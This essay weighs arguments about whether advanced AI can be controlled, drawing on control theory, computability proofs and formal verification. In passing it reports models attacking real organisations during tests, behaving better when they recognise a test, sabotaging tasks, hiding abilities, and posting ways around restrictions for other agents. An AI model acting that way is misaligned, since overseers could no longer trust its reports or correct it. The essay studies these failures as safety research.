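Since $a - 10$ lies between $-15$ and $-5$, less than 1% of the error is left after one unit of time, whatever $a$ is. She can control the system because she knows a bound on its behaviour, even though she never finds out the value of $a$ or the reason for it.

The example survives some unpredictability as well. Add a disturbance $w$ that changes erratically but always stays between $-1$ and $1$:

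$$x' = (a - 10)x + w.$$

When $x$ reaches $0.2$, the feedback pulls it back with a net strength of at least 1, and the disturbance can't push harder than that. So once $x$ is within 0.2 of the target, it stays there, even though nobody can predict where in that range it will be at any given moment. This is full control in the strict sense, so step 3 is false as a general rule.

Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the certainty comes from the assumptions. If $a$ were 12, the error would grow despite the feedback. The controller must also know which way her pushes move the system. If they worked in reverse, the same rule would give $x' = (a+10)x$ and every correction would make the error worse. This worry is plausible for AI, since fine-tuning models to write insecure code also made them praise Nazis. Engineers can usually get their bounds from physics, but AI developers have to rely largely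 on tests, which cover only what somebody thought to test.

Feedback also works only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby illustrate this with a cow. A centre in its brain generates more heat only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin can detect an icy wind and start the response before the blood's temperature changes. They conclude that regulation can never be perfect if it reacts only to errors, and Yampolskiy quotes Ashby making the same point. But the remaining error can be very small. If the controller pushes with 105 times the error instead of ten times, $x$ stays within 0.01 of the target.

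If the disturbance is constant, she can eventually eliminate the error by also pushing against the running total of her past errors. The total grows until it exactly cancels the disturbance. Control theorists regard this total, a single number, as an internal model of the disturbance. Their internal model principle is often stated as the rule that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post, cautions that every word of that statement needs qualification.

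### What delay does

Pushing harder has a cost, because controllers take time to react. Take the case $a = 0$, in which the system stays where it is when nobody touches it, and suppose that each push responds to the error as it was $\tau$ units of time ago:

$$x'(t) = -10\, x(t - \tau).$$

To find the delay at which this stops working, look for a steady swing, $x = \cos \omega t$, that neither grows nor dies out. The left side becomes $-\omega \sin \omega t$ and the right side becomes $-10 \cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. They are equal if $\omega = 10$ and $\omega\tau = \pi/2$, which gives

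$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{20} \approx 0.157.$$

The swings die out if the delay is shorter but grow without limit if it is longer, in which case trying to control the system has made a harmless system harmful. The same thing happens when someone keeps turning the tap of a shower with slow pipes and the water runs alternately too hot and too cold.

At $a = 5$ the longest tolerable delay falls to about 0.121. She could tolerate a longer delay by pushing less hard, but once the delay reaches 0.2, no strength of this simple kind of feedback will work.

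A controller who knew $a$ could do better by calculating where $x$ will be when her push takes effect and pushing against that. In principle this works for any delay, but the calculation becomes so sensitive that a small mistake about the system ruins the forecast. Over one unit of time, an uncorrected error grows 148-fold if $a = 5$ and 55-fold if $a = 4$.

Understanding and speed are therefore partial substitutes. A fast controller can manage with a rough bound on the system's behavior, but a slow one has to know what the system will do next. Much of step 3 still holds for AI because people read and decide far more slowly than AI systems act, and the gap will probably widen.

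### What feedback takes for granted

The controller in the example has a trustworthy measurement of $x$ and responds in time. She can undo any error, however large, and the system isn't trying to defeat her.

If her instrument is wrong by $e$, the system settles at

$$x = -\frac{10e}{10 - a},$$

which can be as much as twice the instrument's error. At $a = 0$ the instrument then reads exactly zero, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

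Developers can log every command that an agent sends, but it is harder to determine why the agent sent it. Pierucci and colleagues discuss Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer to the model that its surroundings were real did not reliably stop its attacks. Another model decided that it was dealing with a simulated copy of the entire internet. Anthropic revised its earlier account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote.

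Measurements are also less trustworthy when models recognise that they are being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested. A superintelligence would presumably be better at recognising tests, so trustworthy measurements get harder to obtain as models improve.

Speed is less of a problem than it seems for one agent doing one task, because the developer can make it wait for a person's permission before it does something like sending money. But people use agents because they are fast, and someone who approves 500 requests a day soon stops reading them. Investigating the attack on Hugging Face meant working through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and Pierucci and colleagues note that the amount of data itself made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. Nobody could have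 supervised those agents by reading their transcripts as they worked. Automatic monitors could keep up, but people would then be relying on another system that they may be unable to explain.

The condition that errors can be undone is easy to overlook, because in the equation $x$ can move any distance and still come back. Suppose instead that the damage is permanent once $x$ reaches 2. At $a = 5$, an error of 1 doubles in 0.14 units of time, so a controller who needs longer than that to react will be too late to prevent the damage.

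Most of what a chatbot does is easy to undo. A user can ignore a bad answer, and a developer can go back to an earlier model. But an agent can take actions whose effects remain after it is switched off, such as sending a password to a stranger. Pierucci and colleagues describe a public wiki on which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts, including techniques for getting around restrictions. Switching off the agents that wrote those posts would not have stopped later agents from reading them. The errors people worry about most with a superintelligence are those that nobody could undo.

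The last condition protects the other three. The number $a$ stays the same whatever the controller does, but an opponent could report that $x$ is zero and wait until she looked away, or until it was too late to correct anything. Current models mostly don't behave like opponents, though some have sabotaged tasks or hidden their abilities when researchers trained or told them to. They also don't reliably obey. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) proposes measuring whether people can stop, override or redirect an AI agent while it works, and finds that current safeguards often fail to ensure that they can.

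This condition probably determines whether people could control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks people would have roughly no chance of controlling a finished superintelligent machine given to them as a black box. Russell considers that the wrong task, because developers can design the machine themselves. If they built one that didn't resist correction, it could report honestly and wait for people to decide, which would make the other conditions much easier to meet. If it did resist, the other conditions would tend to fail too.

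People may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether feedback can steer a system, because a capable system that opposed them would behave well for as long as that served its goals. They may therefore need an explanation of the system more to find out whether feedback can steer it than to do the steering.

### Medicines, employees and animals

People who think that control doesn't require explanation often point to medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium since the mid-twentieth century and still don't fully understand how it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that doctors may reasonably rely on AI systems that nobody can explain, provided careful testing has shown that the systems are accurate.

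This is a good argument for a program that reads X-rays. A randomised trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't, so it can show that the treatment helps without showing how. A trial can test the program in the same way. An explanation can even mislead. Medicine has a long history of treatments that made sense in theory but harmed people.

But drugs meet the conditions for feedback unusually well. A molecule can't detect that it is in a trial, it doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop taking it. Trials fail when those conditions don't hold. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women although nobody had properly tested it for harm to unborn children, and thousands were born with severe malformations that stopping the drug could not reverse. An AI agent that learns, recognises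 tests and acts in the world meets the conditions even less well than thalidomide did.

Employees can recognise a test, and they sometimes work against their employers. No employer can explain what happens in an accountant's brain, but companies trust accountants with millions, relying on contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal. They may also require two people to sign each large payment. Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting one person to act in another's interest when their goals differ. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes the control problem as a version of it for superintelligence.

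The comparison is useful because it shifts attention from the accountant's brain to the controls around her. Developers can restrict an agent's permissions and check its work without knowing anything about its neurons. But the argument understates how much employers know about their staff. Employers are human too, so they can guess what will tempt or frighten an accountant. She needs her salary and wants to avoid prison. It is unclear what would replace those motives in an AI model.

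Requiring two signatures also protects a company only because two people rarely want to commit the same fraud. Two copies of one model could well make the same mistake or agree on the same scheme. Gans lists three conditions under which a control problem arises, including that the AI has more power than the person who switched it on. An accountant can't outwit the auditors, the police and the courts together, but people fear that a superintelligence could do roughly that.

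Domestic animals show that control requires neither a shared language nor greater strength. A horse is several times heavier than its rider and can't explain itself, but people rode horses for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. They controlled horses by breeding from the calm ones and training with rewards and punishments. Developers make AI models in a similar way, by repeatedly adjusting a system they don't understand until it behaves as they want.

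But breeders had plenty of time, and each failure was small. A horse that threw its rider injured one person, and the breeder could choose a different stallion the next year. Horses also don't spend weeks secretly planning an escape. The analogy works because people plan better than the animals they keep, so it supports the claim that people can control systems that are less capable than they are in the ways that matter. With a superintelligence, people would be in the position of horses, which have had little control over what happened to them.

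### Constraint before understanding

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. They argued in September 2026 that understanding may therefore come late or never, and that containment and control may sometimes have to come first. They want methods that can constrain a structure inside a model before anybody can say what it means. Scientists already do something similar when they measure or manipulate a phenomenon long before they can explain it.

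This reverses the order Yampolskiy has in mind, and it seems right for present systems. A hospital that uses a model today can't wait for a complete theory of it, but it can decide which records the model may open. Probes that detect a hidden trigger without explaining it are an early example of what Pierucci and colleagues ask for. But the problem they worry about also limits how far this approach can go, because someone who suppresses a structure she can't interpret doesn't know what else she is suppressing.

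Containment has the advantage of not requiring anyone to interpret the model. The controller in the equation had to be given the range of $a$, which was $-5$ to $5$. A developer who cuts an agent off from the internet sets such a bound herself, and it holds whatever the agent is thinking, as long as the agent is really cut off and can't find a way around. In Anthropic's tests, the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but nobody had made sure this was true.

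## Is there a proof that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

A developer can check that an agent has no internet access by testing the connection or by trying to prove that no route out exists. Yampolskiy thinks that mathematics supports the pessimists. In his 2020 paper, he offers a new proof that full control is impossible, repeats his earlier proof that superintelligence is unpredictable, and quotes a proof by computer scientists that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence.

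### The order "Disobey!"

The first proof goes through the four types of control in the car example, starting with explicit control, in which the system takes orders literally. Yampolskiy adapts the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and imagines giving such a system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it violates the order, because the order was to disobey, and if it disobeys, it also violates the order. He concludes that the system is uncontrolled either way.

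Let $C(o)$ be the set of behaviours that comply with an order $o$. For "Stop the car!", this set contains the various ways of stopping the car. For "Disobey!", a behaviour $b$ would have to satisfy

$$b \in C(\text{Disobey!}) \iff b \notin C(\text{Disobey!}),$$

which no set allows. The order doesn't pick out anything for the system to do, so failing to do it is no sign of a defect in the system. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a soldier won't get a sensible result either, but nobody concludes that armies have no control over soldiers.

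The paradox also applies to the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy considers fully controllable. If somebody added a box for typing orders, the program couldn't follow "Disobey!" any better than a superintelligence could. So either the program isn't fully controllable, or full control doesn't require a system to follow every order. The second is more sensible, because a system that replies that the order makes no sense and waits for another is still within the bounds its owner chose, and the owner can switch it off.

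The proof does establish that no system can follow every order somebody could give it. This was never in much doubt, since people often give orders that conflict. Yampolskiy's more serious worry about explicit control is that the person giving the orders may be malicious. But that is a reason to be careful about who gives the orders, as with cars and guns.

### Handing over the decision

Yampolskiy's example of delegated control, where the system makes the decisions, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would serve these improved people, who don't exist and whose wishes present humanity might hate. The improved people might even decide that having children is wrong and let humanity die out. He concludes that the people alive now would be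 neither in control nor safe.

The first half of this conclusion is nearly true by definition. If the system makes every decision and nobody can overrule it, people aren't in control. The second half relies on his claim that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because an adviser with the same values wouldn't be very useful. This is a mistake, because an adviser who shares our values can still be useful for what it knows. A patient and her doctor can both want her to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows medicine.

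He has no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises between these extremes. But a compromise can work even if both extremes fail, just as a moderate oven can bake bread that a cold one would leave raw and one at full heat would burn.

### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is only a few sentences long. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions.

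In chess, the argument holds if it is about predicting every decision. Anyone who could predict a top chess program's move in any position, without help from a computer, could play those moves against a grandmaster and win as often as the program does. No human plays that well, so no human can predict all of the program's moves.

The proof doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable. If somebody asks a superintelligence for 7 × 8 and it answers honestly, a child can predict the answer, 56, without being superintelligent. The proof therefore establishes only that people will fail to predict *some* of a superintelligence's decisions.

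Nor does it apply to features that many different decisions share. Somebody who has just learned the rules of chess can predict that a well-tested program will make only legal moves. She can also predict that it will beat her. If the program has about 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, it could choose among

$$30^{40} \approx 10^{59}$$

sequences of moves. Her prediction rules out those that end in a loss or a draw, but it doesn't tell her what the program will play, so she can't use it to play as well as the program.

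Yampolskiy knows this and quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes." The stronger the program, the more confident a spectator can be that it will win. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude from this that an agent designing a smarter agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do, but may be able to foresee the consequences by examining the design.

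Control likewise depends on predicting a feature of the system's behaviour, that it will stay within certain bounds. The proof doesn't rule this out, but the chess example makes it look easier than it is. Programmers know all the rules of chess, but nobody has a complete list of what is possible in the world. A tenth-century king's list of every way he knew to attack a castle would have been no help against a twentieth-century army. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that even a superintelligence won't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, so they should expect more surprises there. These gaps in knowledge are a better argument for unpredictability than the proof, though they don't establish that prediction is impossible.

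### The harm problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021), gives the most rigorous of the three proofs. They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes and correctly reports whether program $R$ will harm people on input $D$. They prove that no such procedure exists, because it would also solve the halting problem.

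The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The usual proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Halt always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
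3. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halt predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues then connect halting to harm:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
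3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if $T$ stops. So it harms people if $T$ stops on $I$, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Anyone could therefore use Harm to find out whether $T$ stops, for every $T$ and $I$. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm doesn't exist.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with harm. If the last step of HaltHarm were to print the letter X, the same reasoning would show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print an X. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Safety is such a property, so nobody can build a scanner that correctly reports, for every AI system, whether it is safe.

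### One program instead of all programs

A result about all programs doesn't settle what people can prove about a particular one. Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also points out that a procedure may still solve the halting problem for some inputs.

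Programmers rely on such procedures every day. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program that might try to add a number to a word. The checker can't always tell whether a program would do this, so it avoids the halting problem by also rejecting some programs that never would. The containment strategy of Alfonseca and colleagues can't do the same, because it must let every harmless program run. A developer who is willing to reject some harmless systems doesn't need a strategy that meets that requirement.

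Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is in practice. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes more symbols before it stops than others of the same size. When they wrote, the best five-state program known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. They thought judging a superintelligence would be harder still, and it probably would be. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. It found arguments that worked for these particular programs, although no general method exists for deciding whether a program will stop.

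Step 2 of the harm proof, however, uses a single program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input. So the problem can be undecidable even for one program, if that program will run anything it receives. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence is such a program. They hold that it must be able to simulate any other program and must have at least one harmful action available.

But being able to run any program doesn't make everything about a system undecidable. For example, a program might run whatever code a user types but only be able to show the results on a screen. Nobody can tell in general whether it will finish, but anyone who reads it can see that it never sends an email, because it has no instruction to do so. A developer could also add that instruction and prove that the program never uses it without a password. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent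 solution* uses theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. This argument also leaves open whether the undecidable behaviour is the kind that anybody needs to rule out.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because they think a superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need powerful sensors and must take the state of the world as its input, which current verification methods can't handle. They may be right, but this is a judgment about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem.

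### Will anybody build the right kind of program?

Yampolskiy grants that developers could in theory design an AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He bases this on conference attendance. A large machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people, of whom perhaps 100 attend its safety workshop. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, their share of the work is

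$$\frac{100 \times 10}{100 \times 10 + 9{,}900} \approx 9\%.$$

He infers that people have roughly a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

This is a weak forecast about the people who build AI. The few companies that build frontier models all employ safety researchers, so attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build the first superintelligence. "Arbitrary" also means something different in Rice's theorem, which is about a procedure that must work for every program. Somebody may still be able to verify a particular program, even if a careless developer wrote it.

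His practical conclusion is better than his calculation. Developers did not design today's frontier models to be easy to verify, and they look for evidence of safety mostly after training. Their situation is therefore closer to the black-box case that Stuart Russell warned about.

Newer impossibility results have a similar scope. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concerns any verifier that uses fixed rules and never certifies anything false. It attributes the limit on what such a verifier can certify to a mismatch between what its formal system can describe and how much information a case contains, so a faster computer wouldn't help. But a developer can choose a simpler AI system or add to the verifier's rules.

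Yampolskiy also cites the physicist David Wolpert, who proved that no device can control itself and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. This rules out mutual control but leaves open whether one device can control the other. Wolpert also concludes that no general-purpose control apparatus can work perfectly in all situations, which again concerns full control.

A superintelligence that rewrites itself raises a harder problem, because a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one. Suppose the system approves a successor only after proving it safe, and the successor will rely on its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore can't fully establish that a successor using the same rules will reason reliably. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that this may make it impossible for an AI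 to prove itself or its successors safe. People could reduce the problem by using a separate checker that the AI can't modify, but they would still have to trust the checker's rules, and the AI would have to be unable to bypass the checker.

### Systems built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and conclude that developers should build verifiable ones. They propose starting with a few components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, though there are many other systems that nobody can prove anything about.

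Their first example is an ordinary neural network without loops. It performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. Its input also has a fixed length, say $L$ bits, so the question is decidable in principle by checking all $2^L$ possible inputs. In practice, there are far too many to check. Even a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots has $2^{1024}$ possible versions, or about $10^{308}$.

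They therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it. Let $M(i)$ be the network's output for input $i$, and let $J$ be a judge, a program that returns 1 if an output is acceptable. The combined system gives

$$M^*(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1, \\ o^+ & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $o^+$ is some dull answer that the judge is known to accept, such as a refusal. Every output of the combined system is acceptable to the judge, whatever happens inside the network. So this is a guarantee about a system that contains an unexplained part. It also shows why such a guarantee can be cheap, because all the difficulty has moved into writing $J$. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful answer.

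Agents cause another problem because they run a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. That makes its behaviour decidable again, but they acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, since an agent that must stop after a million steps can still do serious harm on the tenth. A judge that looks at one step at a time may also approve two steps that are harmful only in combination, such as copying a list of patients into a folder and then making the folder public.

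They also answer the objection that real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat a state. But checking all of its states takes a much larger computer, which would then have to be checked too.

### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have a more ambitious plan. They would give a system three things:

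- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, so the plan is an attempt at adequate control. They compare it with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

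The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ if the world model is right, and that the model has a probability $\delta$ of being wrong in some way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the developer can promise only that the risk is no more than about 1%. A better verifier won't help her much. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be pessimistic, so that it covers more possibilities than can occur. This would lower $\delta$, but a model that is too pessimistic will also rule out useful actions.

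Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model except for simple environments. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that modelling biology well enough would take something like a thousand years of progress. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it doesn't replace work on AI safety.

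Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the plan doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can involve probabilities. This answers the charge that the plan's supporters promise certainty, but not the objection about the world model, because somebody has to know enough about the world to calculate the probabilities.

The user may be the hardest thing to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the plan as a way to handle systems that are no longer safe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids this, or build a model of the mind that errs only on the side of caution. Another called it "risible" to think such models could be both reliable and useful. A third thought part of the plan was worth saving, especially for making software more secure.

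### What people can verify now

Work since then has mostly gone in that third commenter's direction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on guaranteed safety, and one method it lists is turning some of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. Its own example suggests that this may work for only some kinds of knowledge. A physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but she couldn't write down how she recognises her mother's face. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that formal verification is very hard to scale and often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning.

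The software around a model is a more promising target for formal verification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. Verifying software used to take enormous expert labour, but AI coding agents may reduce that greatly.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove that an agent's actions obey certain rules at the boundary between the agent and everything else. The proof doesn't depend on the model's goals or how it works, but it holds only if every external effect passes through that boundary. Nobody had ensured the equivalent in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The proof also doesn't cover hardware faults, timing or side channels (indirect routes by which information leaks out). A careless developer could even prove a rule that is only trivially true, such as "the agent never makes a large payment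 without approval" when her description of the system doesn't include payments.

The boundary can stop an agent from sending a file, but it can't detect whether an answer is a lie. *Containment Verification* explicitly excludes truthfulness and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting what the AI's output means. An agent that is blocked from sending a file may still be able to persuade a person to send it.

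Robots face the problem of the world model more directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system to ignore its safety rules. Under the worst of these attacks, the rate at which unsafe plans went ahead fell from over 92% to below 3%. That may be adequate for a robot that moves boxes in an empty warehouse, but not for one that performs surgery. The paper also describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but nobody had established whether their meaning was correct, and a proof that is easy to produce is still of little use if it proves the wrong thing.

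### From certainty to low risk

Nobody can fully control a superintelligence acting in the physical world, because memory chips fail and people make mistakes when they write specifications. Even a proof about a program can't guarantee how the machine running it will behave. This is a much more ordinary reason than any of these proofs gives, and it also rules out full control of a lift. If people accept lifts but not a superintelligence, it must be because they think harm is more likely or would be worse, and the theorems don't measure the likelihood or severity of harm.

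Whether an AI is adequately controlled is a question of probability. Turing's theorem implies that any procedure for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases, but not that it will fail often in practice. Infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten, but only seven of them are in the range from 1 to a million. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any proof that they are safe, and that their confidence is justified for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle this. They conclude that mathematics limits people's ability to use one AI to guarantee that another poses *no* catastrophic risk.

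To meet Yudkowsky's standard, a proof against adequate control would have to show that nobody can keep the chance of failure low. None of these proofs attempts that, and they would all still hold if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. Whether the lack of a proof that advanced AI can be controlled should count against control is a separate question.

Even a good proof of safety would cover only the system it was about. Yampolskiy reprints an argument that somebody could remove the proven safeguards from a system and distribute the result, or independently build an equally capable system without safeguards. Keeping the risk low would therefore also depend on stopping people from building or releasing such systems.

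## Does the absence of a proof of control count against control?

Nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence. Near the end of his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy places the burden of proof "on those who claim that the problem is solvable" and says the absence of a proof "speaks loudly about inherent dangers" of creating superhuman intelligence. He repeated both claims in the 2022 journal version and in *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 article in the newspaper The Hill.

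It is easy to confuse the claim about who owes an argument with the claim about what we can infer from its absence. A pupil who doesn't hand in her homework has failed to do something she owed, but whether this also shows that she can't do the sums depends on whether she tried.

### Does computer science work this way?

To support this burden of proof, Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists like himself normally show that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest resources in solving it.

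This is partly right. Computer scientists do check whether a new problem is a disguised version of one they already know to be unsolvable. For example, a programmer asked to write a tool that finds every infinite loop in every program should know that Turing proved this impossible, and decline. But computer scientists seldom have a proof beforehand that a problem *is* solvable, because the usual way to prove that is to solve it.

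In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of deciding whether an equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians worked on this for 70 years before Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Researchers have also spent decades looking for faster ways to split very large numbers into their prime factors, but nobody has proved whether an ordinary computer can do this quickly.

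A proof that a problem is hard in general doesn't always rule out useful solutions. Most experts believe that no fast method can always find the shortest route through hundreds of addresses, but delivery companies still plan their routes by computer, and the routes are good enough.

Yampolskiy himself notes that companies sell most software without trying to verify it formally. He could rightly reply that a superintelligence deserves more care than a spreadsheet, but his case for the burden of proof would then rest on the size of the stakes rather than on standard practice.

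### In a debate, for a belief, for a decision

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a philosophy paper, separates the duty to *have* enough evidence for a belief from the duty to *supply* evidence in a discussion. Nobody expects someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct to give reasons, but anyone who contradicts her should. Both need good grounds for their beliefs. The duty to supply evidence can pass back and forth as they argue, while each believer always has the duty to have it, even after she has met it.

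As far as belief goes, then, people who think control is possible and people who think it is impossible both need evidence, and people who have none should be unsure. Early in the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy says that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any degree of confidence. By the end, he says that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, which is a very strong claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

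It is less clear who should have to give an argument in a debate. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who thinks that anyone who calls something impossible "owes us an argument", unless the impossibility is obvious. This would put the burden on Yampolskiy. But it is usually much harder to prove that something can't be done than that it can. The optimists would need only one working example, so it is reasonable to ask them for it first.

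The important point is probably who must defend their claim first. *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (2002) discusses disputes in which both sides have made a claim, and treats the order in which they must defend themselves as the open question. The side that goes second must still defend its claim.

Decisions are different again, because something happens even if everyone stays undecided. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man wants an acquaintance to invest in his property, and a rival advises her against it. She will invest only if she is convinced that it is profitable, so if she remains in doubt, the owner loses and the rival wins without having to prove anything. Wigmore called the owner's burden the "risk of nonpersuasion."

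The side that loses out if the doubt remains bears this risk. AI companies mostly keep building despite the doubt, so for now the risk falls on those who want them to stop. Yampolskiy wants the companies to bear it instead. Whether he is right depends on how much harm would come from wrongly continuing or wrongly stopping, and no theory of evidence can settle that.

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, warn against applying legal habits to ordinary argument. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. People in a discussion are often only trying to make a claim more or less believable, and it may not matter whether the belief reaches any particular threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that legal and everyday disputes share a structure,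 and that law's long experience with burdens of proof is useful outside the courtroom.

Hahn and Oaksford seem to have the stronger argument on whether control is possible, because nobody has to settle that question and anyone can assign it a probability, such as 30% or 70%. But someone does have to decide whether to build a superintelligence.

### What the silence is worth

Textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance ("nobody has shown that it's true, so it's false") as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are merely weak, and that other arguments with the same structure are good. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out that scientists draw conclusions from negative results all the time.

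The strength of such an argument depends on how thorough the search was. Someone who has looked in every cupboard of a small flat without finding the cat can conclude that it is out, but not much follows if she has only glanced in from the door. People who trust encryption rely on a similar inference. Many websites have long protected their customers' data with codes that could be broken by anyone able to factor large numbers quickly. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but so many able people have looked for a fast method on ordinary computers that an easy one would probably have turned up.

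*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the usual condition for a good argument from ignorance, which is that people would know if the claim were true. It maintains that some arguments from ignorance are convincing even where this condition need not hold. Acquittals may be an example, since a court can acquit a defendant for lack of evidence without assuming that evidence against the guilty always turns up. But an acquittal settles how to treat the defendant and doesn't oblige anyone to believe he is innocent.

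Bayes' theorem shows how much a missing proof should change a belief. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the missing proof, that people can achieve adequate control of a superintelligence. Let $d$ be the chance that somebody would have proved this by now if it were true. Nobody can prove it if it is false. Once we learn that there is no proof, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

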